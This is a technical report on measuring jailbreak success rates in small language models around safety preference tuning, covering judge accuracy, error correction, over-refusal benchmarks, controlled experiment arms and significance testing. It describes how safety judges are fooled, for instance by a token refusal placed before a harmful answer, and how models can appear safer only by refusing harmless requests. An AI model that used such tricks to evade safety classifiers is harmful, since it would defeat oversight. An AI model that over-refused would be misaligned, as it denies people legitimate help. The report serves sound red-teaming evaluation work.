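Eight published methods for judging jailbreaks give attack success rates (ASRs) from 0% to 92% on the same 330 answers. Human raters counted 22% of those answers as successes. These figures are derived from results in *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

Part of the gap comes from error, and part from disagreement about what counts as success. Some researchers count an attack as successful if the model shows any willingness to help, while others require a complete, usable answer. Either standard can work in a before-and-after test if the judge applies it the same way to both checkpoints. But tuning changes how a model writes, and a judge may make different mistakes once the answers contain more apologies and warnings, or fewer broken sentences.

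### How each kind of judge works

The simplest judge is a program that searches an answer, usually its start, for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. It takes almost no compute and always gives the same result. But it counts gibberish as a success, because gibberish contains no refusal, and it counts an answer that refuses and then complies as a failure. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) put one sentence of apparent agreement in front of each of 287 refusals, and a phrase-matching judge labelled all 287 unsafe.

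Phrase matching is especially risky after preference tuning because it would rate a model as safer if the model showed the "compliance drift" that Wang and colleagues describe.

A trained classifier is a language model fine-tuned on labelled answers to classify new ones. HarmBench's classifier, built on Llama 2 13B, takes a description of a harmful behaviour and an answer, then predicts whether the answer is an example of that behaviour. Llama Guard takes the request and the answer as a conversation and checks them against a list of prohibited content. Their results can differ when an answer is abusive but ignores the request, or when a calmly worded answer fulfils a harmful request that the list doesn't cover.

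Classifiers can also fail on answers in an unfamiliar style. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) reports that HarmBench's classifier did significantly worse after changes in formatting. WildGuard was the most accurate judge in that paper under ordinary conditions, but it was much easier to fool with altered answers than Llama Guard. Zhou and colleagues found that putting a short refusal before a harmful answer changed 8.3% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts to "safe", and a different preface changed 12.3%. Running the judge three times didn't help, because it nearly always repeated the mistake.

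A general-purpose language model can act as a judge if the tester gives it the request, the answer and a written rubric. Under JailbreakBench's rubric, the judge gives one overall verdict. JailbreakRadar's rubric has three conditions: the answer must add something beyond the prompt, stay on topic, and either give some of the requested information or show willingness to give it. An answer that agrees enthusiastically but offers nothing useful can meet all three.

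The wording of the rubric can affect verdicts as much as the choice of grading model. Zhou and colleagues found that putting a perfunctory refusal before a harmful answer flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, even though the rubric included a warning about this case. When they used a shorter rubric with instructions to grade only usable harmful content, the refusal flipped 1.7% of the same model's correct verdicts.

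StrongREJECT gives a score from 0 to 1 instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The judge first checks whether the answer is a refusal, which scores 0. It rates any other answer from 1 to 5 for specificity and from 1 to 5 for convincingness, rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1, and averages them. For example, a vague answer that doesn't refuse might get 1 for specificity and 3 for convincingness. These become 0 and 0.5, so the score is 0.25, whereas a yes-or-no judge might have recorded a full success.

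Computing an ASR from such scores still requires a cutoff, and a small change in wording can move an answer near the cutoff across it. Reporting the average score avoids the cutoff, but an average of 0.3 could mean that 30% of the answers were fully harmful or that every answer was slightly harmful.

Researchers check all these judges against human labels, but human labellers also need a definition of a successful jailbreak. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) rated answers from 1 to 5 and counted partial compliance with heavy caveats as harmful, even if the instructions wouldn't have worked. Huang and colleagues counted only complete, clear answers to the original question. An answer that gave half the instructions, with heavy caveats, would therefore be harmful in the first dataset and a failed jailbreak in the second. Labellers agreed well with one another in both projects,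 which shows that they understood their instructions but doesn't settle which definition is better.

Small models often give answers that are neither refusals nor help, and automatic judges have difficulty classifying these correctly. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, describe an earlier study whose classifier labelled answers as harmful when they contained only placeholder or end-of-text markers, so the researchers had to filter them out. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, which included Gemma 3 1B, found judges slightly less accurate on smaller models' answers. If tuning makes a small model more fluent, judges will mislabel fewer garbled answers as harmful, and the attack success rate (ASR) could fall even though the model complies as often as before.

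### The same answers under different judges

To build their test set, Huang and colleagues wrote 60 harmful questions, applied 11 jailbreak methods to them and sent the resulting prompts to GPT-4o mini. They discarded answers containing phrases such as "I'm sorry", because these are easy to judge, and labelled the remaining 330. Only 73 of those gave a complete answer to the original question.

The table shows how accurately each judge identified successful jailbreaks. The accuracies come from the paper, and the counts and ASRs are calculated from its figures for accuracy, precision (the share of flagged answers that were real successes) and recall (the share of real successes that the judge flagged).

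| Judge | Accuracy | Successes found | False alarms | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 73 | – | 22% |
| Refusal phrases, then Llama Guard | 77.9% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Single question to a language model | 70.6% | 0 | about 24 | 7% |
| StrongREJECT rubric | 80.9% | 18 | 8 | 8% |
| HarmBench rubric | 79.7% | 59 | 53 | 34% |
| Score for breaking OpenAI's policy | 75.2% | 53 | 62 | 35% |
| HarmBench classifier | 80.3% | 62 | 54 | 35% |
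| Score for harm and compliance | 69.4% | 55 | 83 | 42% |
| JailbreakRadar rubric | 29.1% | 72 | 233 | 92% |
| JailMeter | 97.3% | 69 | 5 | 22% |

Accuracy is a poor way to compare these judges because most of the answers were failed jailbreaks. The Llama Guard method flagged nothing, yet it was more accurate than four of the other judges. The judges' ASRs also differ more than they would in an ordinary test, because the researchers had removed refusals, on which judges mostly agree. JailbreakRadar's 233 false alarms partly reflect a looser definition of success, since its rubric accepts incomplete help that the human labellers rejected.

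JailMeter, the researchers' own judge, splits an answer into pieces, selects those relevant to the original question, and repeats the selection until it stops improving. It then judges only the selected pieces. Judging the whole answer without this selection gave an accuracy of 87.9%, compared with 97.3% for the full method, so removing irrelevant text accounts for much of JailMeter's advantage. The 97.3% is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers compared base models and settings on the same dataset they used to measure accuracy.

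Two months later, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on Huang and colleagues' 330 answers and on JailbreakQR, a set of 400 answers, including refusals, from four models under five attacks. Three people labelled each answer as a failure, a partial success or a success, and Mu counted partial successes as successes. One judge was HarmBench's own classifier. The other five ran on the same 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, in a version without refusals so that it wouldn't decline to read harmful text.

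JADES did best on both sets. It breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the response that address each one, and combines their scores. Its accuracy was 92.3% on JailbreakQR and 95.2% on the other set, and it wrongly counted 5.8% and 3.9% of the failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT came second (89.5% and 93.0%), and HarmBench's classifier came third, with 88.3% on JailbreakQR. The two judges that prompt a model for a single verdict, JailbreakBench's and JailbreakRadar's, did noticeably worse on both sets.

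Each dataset came from the team behind one of the judges, so a judge's result on the other team's data is more convincing. JADES did well on the JailMeter team's data, but JailMeter ranked behind JADES, StrongREJECT and HarmBench even there. The answers in both datasets came from commercial models or models with at least 7 billion parameters, so neither study shows how well the judges score answers from smaller models.

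StrongREJECT's results differ widely between the two studies. With GPT-4o mini as the base model, it found about a quarter of the successes and gave an ASR of 8%. Mu's figures imply that with the Qwen model it found 65 of the 73, for an ASR of 24%. A stronger base model does not always find more successes, and when Huang and colleagues ran StrongREJECT on GPT-5.1, it found none. They think more capable models apply its strict criteria more strictly. A developer who reports only that the judge was "StrongREJECT" omits the base model, and that choice can triple the ASR.

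An ASR can also be close to the human figure even when many individual answers are misjudged. On the 330 answers, Mu's results for JailbreakBench work out to 18 missed successes and 30 false alarms. Most of these errors cancelled out, so JailbreakBench's ASR was 26%, 4 points above the human figure. The errors might not cancel the same way on another model's answers.

The two studies provide less evidence on whether a different judge would change how the attacks rank. Mu reports agreement with human labels but no attack success rates. Huang and colleagues re-ran the 11 methods on 12 Llama and GPT models. They got much lower success rates than the original papers for some attacks that restate, split up or repeatedly rewrite a request, which can soften it. Because they generated new answers instead of re-judging the old ones, differences in the target models could explain some of the drop.

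*A Coin Flip for Safety* has clearer evidence that judge errors can change how attacks rank. In one comparison, repeated sampling with small random changes to the prompt had the highest ASR of any attack, but it had the lowest once the researchers multiplied each ASR by the judge's precision, because its many tries had produced many false alarms. The choice of judge can also change how models rank. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%.

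*A Coin Flip for Safety* found that four automatic judges were, on average, only slightly better than chance on a balanced set of harmful and harmless answers. However, people labelled only answers that a version of StrongREJECT had already flagged as harmful, so the set left out obvious refusals, which make up most of what a judge sees. The result shows that judges are bad at separating real successes from convincing false alarms, which is the hardest part of the job, but it provides little evidence about their accuracy on other answers.

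### How a change in style becomes a change in ASR

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful answers that the judge labels harmful, and specificity is the share of all other answers that it correctly leaves unflagged. Together they determine the ASR that a test will report on average:

$$\text{measured ASR} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true ASR} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{true ASR})$$

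Suppose the true ASR is 40% both before and after tuning, but the tuned model surrounds its harmful answers with more warnings and apologies. If the judge then missed more harmful answers, its sensitivity would fall, say from 0.9 to 0.7, while its specificity stayed at 0.9.

| Per 1,000 answers | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful answers that the judge flags | 360 | 280 |
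| Other answers | 600 | 600 |
| Other answers that the judge flags | 60 | 60 |
| Measured ASR | 42% | 34% |

The developer would report an improvement of 8 points when nothing had improved.

A judge with constant errors does less harm. If sensitivity and specificity are the same for both checkpoints, subtracting one measured ASR from the other gives

$$\text{measured change} = (\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1) \times \text{true change}.$$

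If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, a true fall of 10 points is measured as 8. The judge understates the effect but gets the direction right as long as it is better than chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a comparison between two systems can be unfair even when the judge is equally accurate on both. In their example, both systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. It gives the first an ASR of 46% and the second 60%, because it misses more harmful answers from the first and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second.

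Judges' error rates vary with the model whose answers they grade. The token refusal that fooled GPT-4o mini in Zhou and colleagues' tests flipped 39% of its correct verdicts on answers from Vicuna 13B, but 8% on answers from GPT-4. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) used three automatic judges together and checked them against 600 human labels. The judges agreed with the human labels 89.0% of the time overall, but missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology and 11.4% of those in cybersecurity. Their false-alarm rate was 4.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and under 3% for every other model.

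A judge's sensitivity could fall from 0.9 to 0.7, though that would be a large drop. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) cites a finding that small changes in output style raised by up to 24 percentage points the share of harmful answers that a judge missed. If every harmful answer from a tuned model began with a token refusal and the judge were GPT-4o mini with the weaker rubric, a sensitivity of 0.9 would drop to about 0.72. Real tuning would rarely change every answer, and added commentary without a refusal had a much smaller effect, flipping at most 4.8% of any judge's correct verdicts. None of these studies compared the same model before and after preference tuning, so the typical size of the error in that comparison is unknown.

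### Correcting the score with hand labels

A developer can measure the judge's errors by having people label some of the answers. Solving the error formula for the true ASR gives

$$\text{corrected ASR} = \frac{\text{measured ASR} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Epidemiologists have long used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it in the same way and estimates sensitivity and specificity from a labelled sample.

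For the invented example, the developer could draw 200 answers at random from each checkpoint, mix them together and hide which checkpoint each came from. People would find about 80 harmful answers in each sample. The judge would have flagged about 72 of these before tuning and 56 after, along with about 12 of the 120 others each time. The corrected ASRs are then

$$\frac{0.42 + 0.9 - 1}{0.9 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.40 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{0.34 + 0.9 - 1}{0.7 + 0.9 - 1} = 0.40,$$

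and the apparent gain disappears.

Labelling only the untuned model's answers would increase the error. Applying a sensitivity of 0.9 to both checkpoints would give a corrected ASR after tuning of $0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30$, and the false gain would grow from 8 points to 10. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data from an exam benchmark, where judges marked answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On biology questions, a correction that used one set of labels for both models confidently ranked the wrong model higher.

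Fiedler recommends checking the denominator of the formula, Youden's $J$, separately for each model. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. In the biology test, one judge had a $J$ of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by such a small number greatly magnifies any error in the estimates. A low value for either checkpoint is a reason to find a better judge, since no correction can make the result reliable.

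The sample has to include answers that the judge did not flag. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects ASR by multiplying it by precision, which requires labels only for flagged answers. This removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful answers that the judge missed. In the example, the corrected ASR would be 36% before tuning and 28% after, so the entire false gain of 8 points would remain.

Hand labels also bring their own sampling error. If the judge scores another 1,000 answers from each checkpoint, the Rogan–Gladen correction with 200 labels per checkpoint gives a 95% interval of about ±12 points on the change in ASR. Ignoring the judge and comparing the two sets of human labels would do better, at about ±10 points. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler also tested, combines the two sources:

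$$\text{corrected ASR} = \text{human ASR in sample} + \lambda\,\big(\text{judge's ASR on the rest} - \text{judge's ASR in sample}\big)$$

The weight $\lambda$ is larger when the judge agrees more closely with people. With the same 200 labels per checkpoint, the interval narrows to about ±7 points. But a developer who expects tuning to lower ASR by 5 points would still need several hundred labels per checkpoint to show it.

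Published checks are usually smaller and answer a more limited question. In *Mood Matters* (2026), researchers' labels for 120 answers from several models agreed with WildGuard's 91.7% of the time. This shows that WildGuard works reasonably well overall, but a pooled sample of this size can't show whether it makes different errors on each model. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) comes closer to what a before-and-after test needs because it checked judges on answers from both undefended and defended models. HarmBench's judge agreed best with people in both settings.

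### Over-refusal

A model that refuses everything would have an ASR of zero even with a perfect judge, so a test of safety tuning also needs to check whether the model answers harmless prompts.

XSTest has 250 handwritten safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that the safe prompts use alarming words in innocent contexts, such as killing a computer process, and that the unsafe ones serve as contrasts. A model that reacts only to the words will treat both sets alike. OR-Bench likewise adds 600 toxic prompts to its harmless ones as a control. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) counts a model as well calibrated on OR-Bench only if it accepts few toxic prompts and refuses few harmless ones.

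Combining XSTest's 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts into one refusal rate can make the results impossible to interpret. Zhao and colleagues report XSTest refusal rates between 40.0% and 44.0% for Gemma 2 2B. These rates probably cover both sets, because all five match a whole number of prompts out of 450 and three of them are impossible with 250. Rates this high would be alarming for safe prompts alone, but a model that made no mistakes on the full set would refuse 200 of the 450, or 44.4%. If the rates do cover both sets, the original model's 42.2% could reflect nearly perfect behaviour or a combination of many wrong refusals and many harmful answers.

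The older sets may also be too easy for newer models. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) reports that Gemma 3 12B refused 0.31% of OR-Bench prompts in English and 0.58% of a harder extension. Rates in some other languages were higher, reaching 4.75% in Spanish. *ORFuzz* (2025) introduces a set of 1,855 harmless prompts that ten models refused 63.56% of the time on average. An algorithm searched for prompts that trigger wrong refusals, so the high rate doesn't mean that models refuse most harmless requests in everyday use.

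For a before-and-after test, the developer needs harmless prompts that the untuned model sometimes refuses, so that the refusal rate can either rise or fall. Some of these prompts should use the same disguises as the attacks. The Egida study included no such prompts. XSTest alone can't detect small changes, because with its 250 harmless prompts and a refusal rate near 10%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4 percentage points.

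### Plotting ASR against over-refusal

A plot with over-refusal on the horizontal axis and ASR on the vertical axis shows both kinds of failure. Each checkpoint is a point, and the best ones are near the bottom left corner, where both rates are low. Tuning that teaches a model to recognise harmful requests moves the point down, while tuning that only makes it refuse more often also moves it to the right.

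Random refusal gives a baseline for telling these apart. Suppose the untuned model has an ASR of $a$ and an over-refusal rate of $r$, and someone makes it refuse an extra share $s$ of all prompts, chosen by lottery. ASR falls to $a(1-s)$, and the share of harmless prompts that it doesn't refuse falls from $1-r$ to $(1-r)(1-s)$. If $R$ is the new over-refusal rate, then

$$\text{ASR} = a \times \frac{1-R}{1-r},$$

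which is a straight line from the untuned model's point to the corner where the model refuses everything. Tuning that lands on this line has taught the model nothing about which requests are harmful.

The invented results below all show the same fall in ASR, from 45% to 20%.

| Checkpoint | Over-refusal | ASR | ASR with random refusal at the same over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 4% | 45% | 45% |
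| After tuning, version A | 6% | 20% | 44% |
| After tuning, version B | 30% | 20% | 33% |
| After tuning, version C | 58% | 20% | 20% |

Version A is a real gain, and version C is no better than refusing at random. Version B is harder to interpret. It beats random refusal, but the untuned model could probably do the same if told to be more careful, because it already has some ability to recognise harmful requests.

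The developer can test the untuned checkpoint with increasingly cautious system prompts and plot ASR against over-refusal for each. If one of the prompts gives an ASR of 20% with over-refusal at 30%, version B's tuning has made the model more cautious but no better at distinguishing harmful from harmless requests. The tuning could still be useful, since anyone who runs the model can easily delete a system prompt. If version B lies clearly below the curve through these points, the tuning has also made the model better at distinguishing the two kinds of request.

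Each attack needs its own plot, because tuning can help against templates but not against a gradient search. For small models, the horizontal axis should show the share of harmless prompts that the model fails to answer properly, whether by refusing or by writing nonsense. If it showed only refusals, a model so damaged by tuning that it writes only gibberish would sit in the ideal corner, since it gives no harmful answers and no refusals. Counting nonsense as a failure puts that model at the far right.

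## Designing a comparison that isolates the tuning

Even if a laboratory chooses its attacks well, reruns each attack search on every checkpoint and corrects its judge's errors, it may still not know why ASR fell. Further training might have lowered it regardless of what the preference pairs contained, or the tuned checkpoint might have come from a lucky run. Researchers disagree about how much evidence is needed to rule out these two explanations. Developers often test the model once before and once after the stage they added, and attribute the difference to that stage. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of ASRs often don't support conclusions about which system is safer. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* makes a similar argument about noise, but concedes that a small test using few resources can still reveal a large effect.

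A controlled experiment can settle both points for one model of 1 to 4 billion parameters, and a small laboratory can afford it.

### Five arms from one checkpoint

All five arms, or versions of the treatment, start from the same SFT checkpoint. That checkpoint should already refuse some harmful requests, because DPO alone has done little for small models that rarely refuse.

| Arm | Further training |
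|---|---|
| Untouched | None |
| Imitation | SFT on the chosen answers from the safety pairs, without the rejected ones |
| Helpfulness | DPO on general helpfulness pairs |
| Safety | DPO on the safety pairs |
| Mixed | DPO on equal numbers of safety and helpfulness pairs |

Each comparison between two arms answers a different question:

| Comparison | What a difference shows |
|---|---|
| Safety and untouched | The total effect of adding the safety stage |
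| Safety and helpfulness | The effect of what the pairs contain, with the training method held fixed |
| Safety and imitation | What the rejected answers and the DPO loss add to copying safe answers |
| Helpfulness and untouched | Whether ordinary preference tuning changes ASR |
| Mixed and safety | What the laboratory loses or gains by replacing half the safety pairs |

Showing that safety preferences made the model harder to jailbreak requires both of the first two comparisons. Suppose ASR is 40% in the untouched arm, 50% in the helpfulness arm and 40% in the safety arm. The safety arm is 10 points better than the helpfulness arm but no better than the untouched arm, so adding the safety stage hasn't reduced ASR. If ASR instead falls to 30% in both DPO arms, the stage has helped, but the safety content of the pairs doesn't explain why.

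The safety and helpfulness arms also differ in their prompts, so a model might change only because its training included more harmful requests. A laboratory with time for a sixth arm could test for this by training a model on the safety pairs with the preferred answer in each pair chosen at random. That model would be trained on the same text as the safety arm, but without a consistent preference.

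Published experiments on small models usually include only some of these arms. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) has four versions of OPT-350M, a 350-million-parameter model, and shows how the choice of baseline can change the conclusion. The share of harmless answers was 42% for the base model, 48% after SFT, 36% after DPO alone and 44% after both. Compared with the base model, the version with both stages gained 2 points. Compared with the SFT version, it lost 4. (All the scores are even numbers, so the test may have had only 50 prompts, in which case either difference could easily be chance.)

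### Equal data and equal compute

Equal data means that each arm trains on the same number of records for the same number of passes. Half the records in the mixed arm are helpfulness pairs, so its model sees only half as many safety pairs as the safety arm's. If the mixed arm does worse, the cause could be the smaller amount of safety data or interference from the helpfulness data. A further run on half the safety pairs and no helpfulness pairs would separate the two.

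A result from one data mixture also may not hold for others. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* varied the share of general data in its safety SFT from 10% to 60%. Over-refusal didn't rise or fall steadily with that share, and the best balance was at 40–50%. This was SFT, so the best share for DPO could be different.

Equal compute is harder to arrange because DPO uses more compute per record than SFT. The backward pass used to update a model takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. If a forward pass over one answer takes 1 unit, SFT takes 3 units per record. DPO takes 6 units to train on two answers and 2 more to run both through the reference model, for a total of 8. With equal data, the DPO arms therefore use about 2.7 times as much compute, and more if the rejected answers are longer than the refusals.

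The laboratory can train the imitation arm twice, once with the same number of passes over the data as the safety arm and once with enough extra passes to match its compute. If the safety arm is harder to jailbreak than both versions, neither the number of passes nor the amount of compute explains the difference.

Each arm should have its own learning rate, because SFT and DPO usually work best at different rates. Each arm should also get the same number of trial runs, since trying ten settings for the safety arm and one for the rest would be unfair. The trial runs should use requests that are not in the final test. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* recommends a similar division for public benchmarks, with a small fixed set for development and the full set for headline claims.

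### Keeping the measurement the same

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two ASRs are comparable if they meet two conditions. First, both rates estimate quantities worth comparing, with the same kinds of request, the same limits on the attacker and the same definition of success. Second, the test measures those quantities accurately for both systems.

Their main example is an attack called Generation Exploitation, which samples answers under many settings. The paper that introduced it reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B, compared with 31% for GCG. But Generation Exploitation drew 392 answers per request and counted the best one, while GCG got a single answer from its final prompt.

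Chouldechova and colleagues repeated the experiment on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, which are above the small range. They varied the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. With one answer per request, ASR stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The chance of at least one success in 49 answers rose with temperature. They also sent the 7-billion-parameter model 160 plain requests and sampled 50 answers to each at a high temperature, which gave an ASR of 83%. In an evaluation by Chu and others, the best of 17 jailbreak methods had scored 88% on the same model. The judges weren't identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness could have come from repeated attempts.

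A before-and-after test should use the same fixed number of answers and the same sampling settings for all arms. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, recommends reporting results at attempt budgets chosen in advance. Choosing them afterwards would let a developer pick the budget at which the tuned model looks best.

The requests need checking too. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests about political activities in the same set of 160 and found one that a model clearly couldn't answer without breaking OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were harmless. When a test of safety tuning includes requests like these, over-refusal counts as an improvement, because a model that starts refusing harmless questions gets a lower ASR.

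Seemingly minor details can change ASR as much as the tuning does. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* reports GCG results for Llama 3.1 8B under several reasonable set-ups. ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and was 47% without one. In a separate test on Llama 2 7B, mishandling a single space character reduced the attack's success by 28%. Both models are larger than those this report counts as small.

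Small models can be sensitive to the chat template, the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the answer begins. The Manacá developers tried three unfamiliar templates on a version of their 1.7-billion-parameter model from before its safety training. The average probability the model gave to its own words fell from 0.66 to 0.35, and its answers went completely off topic. For example, a question about photosynthesis got an answer about a photograph. A model without safety tuning could therefore look safe in a comparison only because the wrong template made its answers irrelevant.

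Differences in numerical precision can also distort the comparison. Wang and colleagues found that compressing Qwen2.5 models by storing their weights at lower precision slightly reduced jailbreak success, by 15.9% with the most effective method. A laboratory that tested a compressed tuned model against an uncompressed original could mistake this effect for a benefit of the tuning.

The main settings to fix and state are:

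- the chat template and the exact system prompt, including whether there is one;
- the temperature, the number of answers per prompt and the maximum length of an answer;
- the precision of the weights, the software version and the hardware.

The limit on answer length should be generous, because a short limit may cut off harmful text. When the Manacá developers compared their model with four others, up to 32% of answers hit a limit of 512 tokens, so they regenerated all the answers with a limit of 1,024.

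Turning off random sampling doesn't remove all the noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the same model can give different answers on different hardware or in a different batch of prompts, because small rounding errors accumulate. With sampling on, the noise is larger. Chang and colleagues cite a finding by Larsen that a different random seed or temperature changed whether a model refused on about a quarter of prompts. In their own study, Chang and colleagues drew 20 answers to every prompt, which gives a much better estimate than a single answer.

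Test prompts that leak into the training data would favour some arms over others, because only the imitation, safety and mixed arms train on harmful requests. Chang and colleagues removed test prompts that shared a run of eight tokens with the training data. The Manacá developers looked for shared runs of 13 between about 15,000 test items and their 294,223 lines of training text. Neither check would catch a thorough paraphrase, so the laboratory should also hold out whole topics and attack styles.

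### Whether the difference exceeds chance

Even if two checkpoints are equally safe, their ASRs will usually differ a little. A 95% interval shows how large the real difference might plausibly be. For two ASRs $p_1$ and $p_2$, each from $n$ requests, the usual approximation is

$$(p_2 - p_1) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

This formula applies directly to Wang and colleagues' direct-request results for the three small models with both SFT and DPO versions. Each result comes from 70 questions.

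| Model | ASR after SFT | ASR after DPO | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-2B | 0.186 | 0.457 | +0.27 | +0.12 to +0.42 |
| H2O-Danube2 1.8B | 0.414 | 0.514 | +0.10 | −0.06 to +0.26 |
| H2O-Danube 1.8B | 0.614 | 0.600 | −0.01 | −0.18 to +0.15 |

The rise for MiniCPM is too large to be explained by the choice of questions. The interval for Danube2 includes zero, so by this calculation its 10-point rise could be due to chance. The data for the first Danube model are consistent with anything from a substantial fall to a substantial rise.

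The formula assumes that the two sets of answers are independent samples, but Wang and colleagues put the same 70 questions to both checkpoints. Although they ran each experiment five times, $n$ is still 70 because repeating a question doesn't add a new one.

Many safety tests use few requests. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* lists studies that used 40, 50, 100 or 159. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% interval for that single attack success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

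### Pairing the answers

When both checkpoints answer the same requests, the laboratory can check whether each request's result changed. A request that is easy to jailbreak before tuning is often still easy afterwards, so much of the luck in choosing requests affects both checkpoints equally and cancels out in the comparison. Treating the two results as independent therefore overstates the error, as Kübler and colleagues note, citing *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024).

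McNemar's test, from 1947, uses only the requests whose result changed. If the tuning made no difference overall, a changed request is as likely to have got worse as better, like the toss of a coin. Suppose $b$ requests improved (harmful before, safe after) and a smaller number $c$ got worse. The exact p-value is the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{c}\binom{b+c}{i}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

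Both invented cases below have 100 requests, and ASR falls from 40% to 30% in each.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful before and after | 22 | 29 |
| Improved | 18 | 11 |
| Got worse | 8 | 1 |
| Safe before and after | 52 | 59 |
| p-value, treating the samples as independent | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| p-value, McNemar's test | 0.08 | 0.006 |

In case B, the p-value is $2 \times (1 + 12)/4096$, or about 0.006, which is strong evidence of an improvement. ASR falls by the same amount in case A, but eight requests got worse, which suggests that many results are switching between success and failure by chance.

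Published totals don't show how many requests changed outcome in each direction, and McNemar's test depends on those counts. The number of direct requests that succeeded against Danube2 rose from 29 to 36. The test would give a p-value of 0.016 if seven requests newly succeeded and none newly failed, but 0.21 if 15 newly succeeded and eight newly failed. Publishing the result for every request at every checkpoint would let readers run the test.

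Kübler and colleagues developed their version of the test to find out whether compressing a model had damaged it, so they made it one-sided. A laboratory testing safety tuning should use the two-sided version, since ASR sometimes rises. Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing would overstate the error by a factor of about 2.2 in a typical case, with accuracy around 50% and about 10% of results changing.

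### How many requests to test

Before starting, the laboratory should decide what difference it wants to be able to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level with independent samples, each arm needs about

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

requests. The 7.85 comes from the two chosen percentages. To tell an ASR of 40% from one of 30%, the calculation is $7.85 \times (0.24 + 0.21)/0.01$, or about 353 requests per arm. A change as large as MiniCPM's would need only about 43, which supports the point that small tests are good enough for large effects. A change like Danube2's would need about 387.

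For paired results, the approximate number is

$$n = 7.85 \times \frac{f}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

where $f$ is the share of requests whose result changes. In case A, $f$ is 0.26 and the laboratory needs about 204 requests. In case B, $f$ is 0.12 and it needs about 94, or somewhat more with the exact test. A pilot run on requests reserved for development can give a rough value for $f$.

Requests whose outcomes never change take time to run without helping to detect a difference, so Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those that are unlikely to change. A laboratory could drop requests that the untouched checkpoint refuses under every attack, but the ASRs on the remaining requests would be too high to represent the model's general safety, and the laboratory would miss any new weakness on the dropped ones. Dropping them is risky for the helpfulness arm because its ASR may well rise.

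The core experiment has 13 checkpoints, with three runs of each trained arm, and tests each checkpoint on 200 requests. At the speeds Ehghaghi and colleagues reported, running templates, a rewriting attack and a short gradient search on all 13 would take 52 to 156 hours (two to seven days) on one graphics processor, not counting training, judging or a longer search.

### Many answers to one request

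Sending 200 requests through nine templates produces 1,800 answers, but they are not independent, because a request that becomes harder to jailbreak under one template will often become harder under the others. If these changes have a correlation of 0.3 between templates, the variance of the average change is $1 + 8 \times 0.3 = 3.4$ times what a formula for independent answers would give, so the true standard error is about 1.8 times as large as the formula's.

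Errors of this size seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations of language models report standard errors 40% to 60% too small. It addresses this by resampling whole questions. In a jailbreak test, this means drawing 200 requests at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, keeping every answer to each one drawn, and recalculating the difference between the arms. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the differences gives the interval.

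Testing several attacks and comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. Five attacks and four comparisons make 20 tests. If nothing had changed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 64%. The Holm correction, which the Manacá developers used, requires the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.0025, the next below 0.0026, and so on. Case B, with a p-value of 0.006, would no longer count as significant. A better plan is to name one main comparison in advance, such as the safety arm against the untouched arm under held-out templates, and treat the rest as exploratory.

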